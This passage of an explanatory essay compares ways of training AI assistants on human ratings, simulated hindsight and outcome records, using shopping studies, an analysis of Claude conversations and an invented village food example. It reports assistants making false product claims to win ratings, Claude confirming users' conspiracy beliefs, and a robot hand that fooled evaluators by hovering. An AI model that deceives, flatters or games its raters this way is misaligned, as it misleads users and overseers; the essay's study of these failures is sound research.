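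The researchers then recruited 200 people in the United States to shop with the eight-billion-parameter chatbots. In each of ten scenarios, ten people used the RLHF chatbot and ten used the RLHS chatbot. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which was used to calculate the regret rate.

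| Average result | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer with only the immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between the chatbots and might have released the worse one, whereas the hindsight ratings ranked them correctly.

This is good evidence that simulated hindsight can reduce false claims about products, but the task was unusually easy to judge. A buyer who learns that her television lacks 8K knows what went wrong and which claim was false, while someone with failing kidneys may not know either. Participants spent about five minutes on the task, read answers the chatbots had generated in advance, and did not spend their own money.

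In another test, with ten scenarios and 30 people in each, the judge, Llama-3.1-70B, chose the same store as the majority every time. This agreement is reassuring when people can tell which store served them better, but such a judge would also repeat their mistakes.

Even in the shop, customers judging in hindsight missed some losses. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models, priced at $950 and $770, had them, but a chatbot trained with RLHS said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and got the racks he wanted, so he had no apparent reason to complain. His true utility was only 0.81, because he had paid $180 too much. To recognize the loss, he would have had to know that the cheaper dishwasher also had adjustable racks.

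Liang and colleagues call this kind of feedback partial hindsight, because the judge learns only about the chosen product. They also tested oracle hindsight, which shows the judge the full information. A shop can provide this from its product table, but a village clinic has no record of what would have happened if a patient had eaten different bread.

### Whether simulated outcomes are enough

Liang and colleagues use simulated outcomes because letting people suffer real ones would be slow and sometimes wrong. They argue that mistakes in the world model don't give the assistant an incentive to distort it, because those mistakes don't depend on what the assistant says.

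The argument is right about persuasion but does not solve the problem of false beliefs. Suppose an assistant praises three foods to a villager until she believes they are all equally safe. A separate simulator has learned from village records that badly prepared cassava is dangerous, but, like everyone else, it has no information about birthwort. The made-up numbers are the chances that she stays healthy for 30 years if she eats each food regularly.

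| Food | Villager's forecast | Simulator's prediction | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly prepared cassava | 98% | 70% | 70% |
| Bread with birthwort seeds | 98% | 98% | 70% |
| Clean bread | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Simulated hindsight removes the reward for praising the cassava, but it doesn't help with the contaminated bread, because the simulator shows the judge a long and healthy life for the person who eats it. If that bread is slightly cheaper than clean bread, the judge will prefer the assistant that recommends it, and training will make the recommendation more common.

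This can happen even if nobody distorts the simulator, because training favors recommending any food whose safety the simulator overestimates. It is more likely when the same model is both assistant and simulator, since an error about birthwort would then affect both the advice and the test of the advice.

Liang and colleagues also used the assistant's own model as the simulator. True utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the 70-billion-parameter simulator, so a less accurate simulator still helped considerably. But the researchers had invented the products, so there were no popular misconceptions about them for a model to learn. The experiment therefore tested the effect of ordinary inaccuracy, but not of a shared false belief about a toxin.

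The assistant may also influence how the judge interprets an outcome. In RLHS, the judge considers both the simulated result and the earlier conversation. If an assistant told a villager that stomach pain means the food is cleansing her body, she might still rate the advice highly even when the simulator correctly predicted the pain.

Real outcomes can correct a simulator. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained tool-using agents to predict what each software tool would return, and used the actual responses to improve the agents' actions. On a customer-service test, one eight-billion-parameter model succeeded 6.4 percentage points more often than it did with a method that used the responses without learning to predict them. Learning from real consequences can therefore make hindsight more useful. But software tools respond in seconds, so an agent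 can correct thousands of predictions before one slow harm, such as a villager's kidney failure, appears.

Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight becomes more accurate as the judge sees further ahead. Suppose each year counts γ times as much as the year before, where γ is less than 1. After the judge has seen n years, the later years can change the difference in total utility between two options by at most

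γⁿ × (best yearly utility − worst yearly utility) / (1 − γ).

If γ is 0.95, the unseen years account for up to 60 percent of the largest possible difference after the judge has seen 10 years, and up to 21 percent after she has seen 30. The proof assumes that she is more likely to prefer the better of two records. It covers only the error from seeing part of each record, so it does not limit the error from a simulated record that is false.

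### Mistakes people make in hindsight

A judge who sees real consequences may still be wrong about their causes. Suppose five of every 100 villagers fall ill after eating goat and five of every 100 fall ill after eating clean bread, in both cases for reasons unrelated to the food. The villagers already believe goat is harmful, so they blame it for the illnesses that follow it but attribute those that follow bread to bad luck. Their ratings in hindsight will therefore be worse for goat than for bread, even though the illness rates are identical.

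Asking them only whether they fell ill, and not why, would avoid this shared bias.

The opposite mistake is to miss a real cause. A Danube villager with kidney disease knew how her life had turned out, but she didn't know that her bread had caused the disease, so she had no reason to give the bread a lower rating.

People may also get used to what they have lost. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological research suggesting that people habituate, so a short-term gain in well-being may not last. A similar process after a loss would make hindsight ratings depend on when the developer asks. Suppose a villager would rate her life 8 out of 10 if she were healthy. She rates it 3 in her first month on dialysis and 7 two years later. The harm appears to shrink from 5 points to 1, although her kidneys have not improved.

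A patient who rates her happiness at two different times could be sincere and correct both times. But she also has an interest in her health, her free time and the success of her plans, and she may still spend three days a week attached to a machine. A developer should ask what she can no longer do as well as how satisfied she is. Asking several times would also show whether a better rating came from recovery or from getting used to the loss.

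### Ratings from people who acted on an assistant's advice

Conversations with deployed assistants provide some evidence about hindsight outside the laboratory. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. This is the risk that a conversation will give someone false beliefs, replace their value judgments with the assistant's, or lead them to act against their own values. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which develops Claude.

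A Claude model classified the conversations, which let the researchers study them without reading users' messages. According to Anthropic, about one conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of false beliefs. In some of these, Claude told users that ordinary events proved that people were conspiring against them. Claude agreed too readily with what users already believed more often than it invented false information.

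To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs up, compared with all rated conversations |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Higher |
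| Signs that the user had made value judgments that were not her own | Lower |
| Signs that the user had acted against her own values | Lower |

The lower ratings seem to match the shopping study, where people changed their minds after seeing what they had bought. Similarly, some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and said, "it wasn't me". But the comparison is partly circular, because the classifier often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs up. The classifier would also have missed users who regretted sending a message but never told Claude.

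The ratings also came from different conversations, not from the same users before and after they acted. Users chose which conversations to rate, and Anthropic thinks they probably rated the very good and very bad ones most often. The lower ratings therefore show that some people condemn advice after acting on it, but not how many.

The high ratings from users who had adopted false beliefs are more troubling for hindsight feedback. Some of these users ended relationships, confronted supposed conspirators or prepared public announcements. They lost money, damaged relationships or faced legal trouble, and most still believed what Claude had confirmed. A man who thinks his family is spying on him may see a consequence of that belief, such as a broken relationship, as further proof of it.

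The classifier judged these beliefs from single conversations, so it may have labeled some true beliefs as false. More than 95 percent of its severity ratings were within one level of human raters' on a four-level scale, but neither the classifier nor the raters could check what had happened in users' lives.

A reward model trained on the thumbs-up data would probably favor risky conversations, but developers don't have to use such data directly. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, and had the reward model pick the best of up to 32 replies to each. Picking from more replies did not change the share of disempowering answers much, so the reward model neither reproduced the users' apparent preference nor made disempowering answers much less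 common.

### Proposals to train for long-term well-being

Several researchers now want developers to measure what happens well after a conversation ends. Anderson and colleagues propose that AI companies offer at least one opt-in mode designed for long-term well-being. Users could ask the assistant to carry out requests, think with them or challenge them, and they could always overrule it. Days or weeks later, users who agreed would answer questions about regret, clarity and progress toward their goals.

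Training on these answers creates a credit-assignment problem, because the developer must work out which actions deserve credit or blame for a result. Anderson and colleagues describe someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a romantic interest likes her. Each time, the assistant says the other person is probably just busy. No single answer is clearly bad, but over several weeks they may keep her from facing the truth. If she later reports regret, the developer has one rating for perhaps 40 replies, and that rating also reflects her friends' advice, her work and her health.

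Other influences on well-being also make small effects hard to detect. Suppose well-being scores on a ten-point scale vary between people with a standard deviation of 2, and one style of reply improves the average by 0.1. A developer would need about 6,300 people for each style to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. About 250 people for each style would be enough to detect a 0.5-point difference in immediate ratings with the same spread.

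Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal. The easiest to collect is a rating of each reply for behavior that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone consider another person's point of view. This rating gives quick feedback, but unless researchers first check that the behavior leads to better outcomes, it only trains the assistant on the psychologists' forecasts.

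A signal that takes more resources to produce comes from a value model, which predicts how a conversation will turn out from what has happened so far. The developer can reward each reply by how much it changes the prediction. If the predicted well-being score goes from 5.0 to 5.2, then to 4.8 and then to 6.0, the rewards for the three replies are 0.2, −0.4 and 1.2. The rewards add up to the total improvement of 1.0, so the assistant can't increase its total reward by making the prediction go up and down.

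This divides up the credit, but the developer may still be measuring the wrong outcome. For example, a value model trained on user satisfaction would assign a high value to confirming a conspiracy theory, because users who believe the theory tend to rate those conversations well.

The signal that takes the most resources to collect is a comparison of whole conversations, or series of conversations, by how they turned out, such as which left the user with less regret. The developer then doesn't have to decide which reply was responsible for the outcome. But regret is only a partial guide to harm. The customer with the $950 dishwasher had no regrets, because people can't regret missing an option they never knew about.

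Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, also argue for longer horizons, but acknowledge that it is hard to attribute effects to AI because people use it alongside many other influences. Methods that follow people over time, such as diaries and repeated surveys, are difficult to run at scale, and their results usually arrive too late to affect how developers train the model.

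Random assignment would help separate an assistant's effects from other influences. If a company randomly gave half of the willing users one version of an assistant and the other half another, other influences on their well-being would tend to balance out. The company could then attribute a difference in later well-being to the version, although not to any particular reply. The trial would still take as long as the effects took to appear, and the company might have replaced both versions by then. The results would also apply only to people who agreed to take part.

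Tracking consequences over a longer period does not fix a poor measure. Denton and colleagues point to recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos people see. Their designers first optimized for clicks and later for "long-term value", which they mostly measured by whether people kept using the service. Someone who can't stop scrolling scores very well on that measure. An assistant trained on continued use could likewise be rewarded for making people dependent on it.

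Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that follow-ups may be noisy, invade privacy and lead to paternalism. They say participation should be voluntary, companies should collect as little data as possible, and the assistant should explain why it disagrees with a user. They admit that labels and default settings can still steer people's choices. These protections are sensible, but they don't settle what counts as a good outcome. A user who leaves a secure job to paint may be poorer and more anxious a year later but still glad she did it. An assistant trained on income or anxiety would discourage that choice, while one trained on the user's later judgment would encourage it.

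## Combining judgments with outcome records

Someone who leaves a secure job to paint can judge better than anyone else whether painting is worth the lost income, but records of people who made the same move may predict the lost income better than she can. With hindsight feedback, a developer would wait until she had seen the results and then ask her for one overall rating. A developer can also combine the two kinds of evidence by using each for a different purpose, by correcting people's judgments for their false beliefs, or by deciding case by case which to trust.

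### People choose the measure and outcomes settle what affects it

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a form of government that uses both judgments and measured outcomes. Elected representatives would define national welfare and measure it after the fact. Speculators would bet on which policies would raise it, and a proposal would become law when the betting clearly favored it. Hanson's slogan for this is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy combines people's values and their information, and that he wants to change only how it combines information.

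Suppose a Danube village council in 1965 is deciding whether to buy a machine that sieves weed seeds out of the wheat. The villagers have chosen to measure welfare by the share of people in good health at 60. Traders can buy a contract that pays $1 if a randomly chosen villager is in good health at that age. In one market, bets count only if the council buys the machine, and in another they count only if it doesn't. After the council decides, the organizers cancel the bets whose condition wasn't met and return the money. If the contract costs 80 cents with the machine and 76 cents without it, traders expect good health at 60 to be four percentage points more common if the council buys the machine.

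This works even if the villagers know nothing about birthwort, because kidney disease lowers their measure whatever they blame for it. A trader could also profit from evidence that others neglect. For example, Ivić, who had fed birthwort seeds to rabbits, could have bet on the machine while most scientists suspected other causes.

Hanson assumes that governments often adopt bad policies because they ignore people who know better, that it isn't hard to tell afterwards whether a nation is doing well, and that betting markets are good at combining information. He supports the last assumption with cases where markets beat official forecasts, including forecasts of Florida weather and Hewlett-Packard's printer sales. Traders in those markets find out fairly soon whether they were right. Someone betting on villagers' health at 60 might wait 30 years to be paid, so she has much less reason to study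 the flour.

Called-off bets can also mislead the council about causes. If the council would buy the machine only after several good harvests, traders should expect better health in a village that has the machine, even if sieving does nothing. The same confounding affects records of what people choose to eat. The council could avoid it by occasionally using a lottery to decide whether to buy the machine.

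A developer can divide the work in the same way without a market. People choose the outcome measure, and a model trained on records predicts how each option will affect that measure. The villagers' mistakes about food then matter only if they affect the choice of measure, for example if the villagers counted every meal of goat as a misfortune.

A measure can also leave out something people care about. If a hospital measures only recovery, a nurse who secretly reads a patient's diary does nothing wrong by that measure. In Hanson's longer paper, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, the measure can include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves, so a hospital could count privacy violations directly, though someone would still have to discover them. The paper also recommends that the agencies measuring welfare be closely monitored and independent of other institutions.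 This matters because the institutions being judged can distort the record, as a school kitchen could by talking parents out of visiting the clinic.

### Facts and values in one label

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that futarchy would succeed, because he doesn't think values and beliefs separate so easily. A single label combines the two. Suppose two villagers agree that eating goat gives one person in ten a fever, and agree on how bad a fever is. One calls goat harmful, but the other doesn't because she would want stronger evidence before condemning her neighbors' cooking.

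A developer might ask people only for facts and then apply a rule to their answers. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gives the same result as asking people to apply the rule themselves. They invented four rules, including a school meal policy that banned features such as high sugar content, and collected 2,000 images or short texts for each rule. One group of participants said which of three features each item had, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted the item as a violation if it had any of them. Another group saw the rule and said whether each item broke it. Twenty people from each group judged each item.

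The two methods should have agreed, because the rules depended only on the three features. But people were less likely to say an item broke the rule than to say it had a banned feature. The average gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and for a rule about dogs in apartments, and less than 8 points for a dress code and a rule about online comments. The difference was statistically significant for 37.8 percent of individual meals and for 63 percent of the meals people disagreed about most.

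Telling the fact-finding group what the features would be used to judge, such as whether the meals were "healthy and wholesome", did not close the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge violations because a wrong accusation, unlike a wrong description, might hurt someone. They present this as one interpretation and did not test it directly.

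Training on the factual answers made models find too many violations and reduced their accuracy about as much as adding 20 to 40 percent random noise to the labels. Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that a system meant to judge violations should learn from people's direct judgments of violations.

That is good advice for a developer who wants to enforce a rule as people would. But a kitchen that wants to know how much sugar children are eating should weigh the sugar, because neither group of participants could see it in a photograph. The experiment is therefore a stronger objection to asking people for both the facts and the values than to measuring the facts. Even with measurements, someone has to decide how many grams count as "high", and parents might choose a stricter limit in the abstract than they would after seeing which meals it bans.

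Learning facts can also change people's values. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) found that participants rated a behavior as more moral after learning that it was common and less moral after learning that it was uncommon. If villagers learned that most families eat goat, they might come to approve of it because it is popular rather than because it is safe. Participants' ratings changed less for harmful behaviors than for questions of fairness or convention, which is mildly reassuring for a measure of harm. A developer should still let people revise the measure after they see what it leads to.

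### Correcting for what the judge believes

A developer who already has people's ratings or choices can try to work out what those people believed when they made them. In one early experiment with human feedback, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered in front of the ball but appeared to be holding it, so the evaluators approved. A developer who knew that the evaluators believed they saw a grasp could treat their approval as approval of grasping the ball, rather than of hovering in front of it.

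Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use this idea to infer what people value from their choices. In one example, a man takes a route past a noodle shop, which is closed, and eats at a vegetarian cafe. If he knew the shop was closed, he probably wanted to eat at the cafe, but if he didn't, he may have wanted noodles and settled for the cafe.

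Their method considers many possible people, each with a different combination of values, beliefs and ways of planning, and calculates how probable each one is:

P(person | choices) ∝ P(choices | person) × P(person).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A hypothesis about what a person is like becomes more probable if such a person would have been likely to make the observed choices.

Different combinations of values and beliefs may explain the same choices equally well. Suppose a developer knows that a village's bread contains a contaminant that damages the kidneys, and sees a villager buy it every week. The villager may value her kidneys but think the bread is safe, or she may know about the danger and not care. If the developer initially considers these explanations equally likely, and both predict that she will buy the bread, they stay equally likely however many loaves she buys.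 Now suppose she refuses a painkiller that everyone knows can damage the kidneys. If 90 percent of people who value their kidneys would refuse it, compared with 10 percent of those who don't, the probability that she values hers rises from 50 to 90 percent.

Evans and colleagues compared the method's conclusions with people's. When 40 participants explained the man's route in their own words, the three most common kinds of explanation were the three the method rated highest, including that he thought the noodle shop was open. In another test, someone ate at a doughnut shop twice and at the vegetarian cafe once. The method gave a 59 percent probability that this person preferred the cafe overall, because temptation could explain the doughnut shop visits, and 54 percent of 50 participants also concluded that the person preferred the cafe.

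These comparisons show that the method's conclusions about simple situations roughly match people's, but not that either are right about what the person valued. Evans and colleagues say that future work needs a standard other than human guesses.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when this kind of correction can succeed. They describe whatever a person rates by its features, such as how nourishing a food is or how much it damages the kidneys. The person gives each feature a value. Then

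- rating = sum of (strength she believes the feature has × value she gives it)
- true value = sum of (strength the feature actually has × value she gives it)

The developer knows the ratings and wants the true values. Suppose a villager rates the contaminated bread and the painkiller.

| | Kidney damage she believes in | Actual kidney damage | Nourishment | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated bread | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
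| Painkiller | 1 | 1 | 0 | −10 |

The developer learns from her rating of the bread that she gives nourishment a value of 4. That rating doesn't show how she values her kidneys, because she doesn't think the bread affects them. Her rating of the painkiller shows that she gives kidney damage a value of −10. By her own values, the bread is therefore worth 4 − 10 = −6, although she rated it 4.

The developer can always recover the true values if the actual features of every case are a weighted sum of the features the person believes the rated cases have. Here, the bread's actual features (damage 1, nourishment 1) are the sum of the features she believes the painkiller has (damage 1, nourishment 0) and those she believes the bread has (damage 0, nourishment 1). Lang and Forré call a model of someone's beliefs complete when no ambiguity about the true values remains. Advance knowledge of her values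 can also remove the ambiguity, but without it the weighted-sum condition is necessary.

In one example, a code reviewer overlooks a security flaw. If she never notices a flaw in any program she rates, her ratings are consistent with flaws having any value, good or bad, so the developer might end up rewarding them. Adding one program whose flaw she does notice solves the problem, even if she still misses the original one.

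To calculate the bread's value, a developer has to know that it damages kidneys and that she believes it doesn't, and her ratings contain neither fact. A developer who also thought the bread was safe would enter 0 for its actual kidney damage and conclude that it was worth 4. Modeling people's beliefs can therefore recover what they care about, but the developer has to learn what foods do from another source, such as kidney records.

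A developer who is wrong about someone's beliefs can also mistake a real preference for an error. Suppose the painter gives her heart drug a low rating because it makes her too drowsy to paint. A developer who assumes that she overestimates its dangers would raise the rating, and the system would recommend a drug she has good reason to refuse. The developer could check this assumption by asking her what she thinks the drug does.

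Lang and Forré prove that the developer doesn't need to know a person's beliefs exactly. A broader model also works if it is complete and can represent every combination of true values and ratings that the correct model allows. But the broader model is at least as ambiguous as the correct one, so the developer may need ratings of more varied cases. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from large AI models, whose internal representations may include the features people care about. The proposal is theoretical, and an AI model that had learned the villagers' beliefs about bread might not represent the bread's danger at all.

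### Following experts where they agree

Another way to combine the signals is to choose between them for each training example. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, propose this rule:

- where experts consistently make the same decision, the label is their decision
- everywhere else, the label is the recorded outcome

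They applied it to a child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which reports to investigate. The county gives them predictions from a model trained on one outcome, whether a child is later removed from home. Removal is a serious sign of danger, but some children at risk can stay with their families if they get help. A model that predicts only removals may give those children low priority.

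The records also have gaps. The county learns what an investigation would find only if a call worker orders one, just as the invented village has no meal records for foods that nobody will eat. If experts always dismiss a certain kind of case, the records contain no outcomes for it, and the experts' agreement may be the only evidence.

Only one worker assessed each call, so De-Arteaga and colleagues could not count votes. They trained a model to predict the workers' decisions and looked for cases where it gave one decision a probability above 95 percent. Such a prediction might reflect the habits of a single worker, such as one who handled all the night calls. They therefore calculated how much giving each worker's past decisions slightly more weight would change the prediction, and excluded cases where the prediction depended too heavily on one or a few workers.

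The researchers tested the rule on 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014, before the county began using its model. They also checked its predictions against two outcomes that were not used to train any of the models: whether a social worker found the report justified, and whether the family was offered services. A model trained only on removals did poorly at predicting these two outcomes, and one trained only on call workers' decisions did poorly at predicting removals. The combined model predicted the two outcomes considerably better than the removal model did, and it predicted removals about as well.

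This is encouraging, but the check covered only calls that workers had chosen to investigate. The finding that a report is justified is also a judgment, made by a social worker who could make some of the same mistakes as the call workers.

De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the combined labels will be at least as accurate on average as outcomes alone if, in the cases where experts agree, their decisions match the real target at least as often as the recorded outcomes do. This follows because the two sets of labels differ only in those cases. The condition is hard to check because, as the researchers acknowledge, records of decisions don't show whether experts who agree are correct or share a mistake.

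### When the experts agree and are wrong

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the effect of a shared mistake by simulating 20 staff members who decided which emergency patients needed priority, using real patient measurements. The recorded outcome was admission to hospital, but elderly patients and those in severe pain also needed priority. The table gives the probability that a model ranks a random patient who needs priority above a random patient who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

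| Mistake the staff make | Trained on outcomes | Trained on decisions | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss 72% of younger patients without severe pain who will be admitted | 0.796 | 0.432 | 0.860 |
| Miss 80% of women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| Miss all women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

The combined model did best in the first two simulations, even though a model trained only on the same decisions did worse than guessing in one of them. When staff miss 80 percent of the women who need priority, their decisions are still inconsistent, so the rule uses outcomes for those women. But when staff turn away every woman, the rule treats their consistency as expertise and discards outcomes that would have shown the mistake.

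The rule would also have replaced a correct record of kidney disease from the Danube bread with the label "safe", because nearly everyone agreed that the bread was safe. In the invented village, where people agree about all 100 foods, the rule would copy their labels, including the eight wrong ones, and never use the meal records.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest treating a large change in how often the model selects people from different groups as a warning sign. In the simulations, adding the staff's decisions lowered the selection rate for women relative to men by 59 percentage points when the staff turned every woman away, and by 10 to 21 points when the bias was less complete. But a large change can also be a correction, as it would be if a model stopped underestimating how sick Black patients are. The test would not have helped with the bread, because no group of villagers distrusted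 it.

Some mistakes affect both signals. If doctors wrongly expect a patient to die and withdraw treatment, the withdrawal may cause the death they predicted. The judgment and the outcome then agree, so combining them won't reveal the error.

A developer can reduce the danger of shared mistakes by following experts' agreement in only one direction, as De-Arteaga and colleagues recommend in some settings. The system could accept warnings that experts agree on but check agreed claims of safety against the records. It would then have used the kidney records for the Danube bread, but it would also have kept the old, mistaken warning against giving infants peanuts.

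### Both signals in the invented village

Under this one-sided rule, the village kitchen bans the 12 foods that villagers condemn and uses meal records for the other 88, banning any food with four illnesses in 20 meals. The villagers condemn the seven toxic foods that have no records, and the records usually reveal the three that nobody suspects. On average, the kitchen misses 0.3 toxic foods and bans 6.4 safe ones, five because villagers condemn them and 1.4 because they reach four illnesses by chance.

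To reduce wrong bans, the village could serve 20 test meals of each condemned food and let the results override the judgments. Wrong bans would fall from 6.4 to 1.4. But the village would also clear some toxic foods that happened to cause few illnesses in the tests, raising the number missed from 0.3 to 1.1. The test meals would also cause about 47 illnesses.

The judgments are useful even with test results. Seven of the 12 condemned foods are toxic, compared with three of the other 88, so the kitchen should require less evidence to keep a ban than to impose one. In the last row of the table, three illnesses are enough to keep a condemned food off the menu.

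| How the kitchen decides | Toxic foods missed | Safe foods banned | All errors | Illnesses from test meals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the villagers | 3 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Use existing meal records only | 7.3 | 1.4 | 8.7 | 0 |
| Judgments for condemned foods, records for the rest | 0.3 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 0 |
| Test meals override judgments | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 47 |
| Test meals, with a lower cutoff for condemned foods | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 47 |

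The option with the fewest errors isn't necessarily the best. Compared with trusting the villagers' warnings, letting test meals override them avoids about 4.9 wrong bans but misses about 0.75 more toxic foods. Even without counting the 47 illnesses, the tests are worth running only if missing a toxic food is less than about 6.6 times as bad as banning a safe one. That might be true in a famine but is unlikely in a good year.

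Test meals, like ordinary meal records, would miss slow poisons. If one of the seven toxic foods that villagers condemned were a slow poison like birthwort, the average number of missed toxins would rise from 1.1 to 1.9 in a kitchen that let test meals override the villagers' judgments, but stay at 0.3 in one that trusted their warnings.

The village may be able to get some of the evidence without test meals. If one family condemns goat and its neighbors eat it, the neighbors' health records can show whether goat makes people ill, as long as the families are otherwise similar. Laboratory tests can detect the cyanide in cassava. The kitchen could then lift the villagers' bans that good evidence contradicts and keep the bans on foods that nobody can safely test.

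### What each design repairs and what it costs

| Design | Error it repairs | Cost or remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People choose the measure, and outcomes settle what affects it | False beliefs about causes | Slow results, confounded records, and no protection for anything the measure leaves out |
| Model the judge's beliefs | Wrong conclusions about what people value when they act on false beliefs | The developer must already know the facts and what the judge believes |
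| Follow experts where they agree, and outcomes elsewhere | Inconsistent mistakes by experts, and gaps in the outcome records | Adopts mistakes that all the experts share, even when the records are correct |
| Trust warnings, and check claims of safety against records | Unrecognized harms that show up in the records | Keeps every false alarm: 6.4 wrong bans in the village |
| Let test meals override warnings | Most false alarms | About 47 illnesses in the village, more missed toxins, and no defense against slow poisons |
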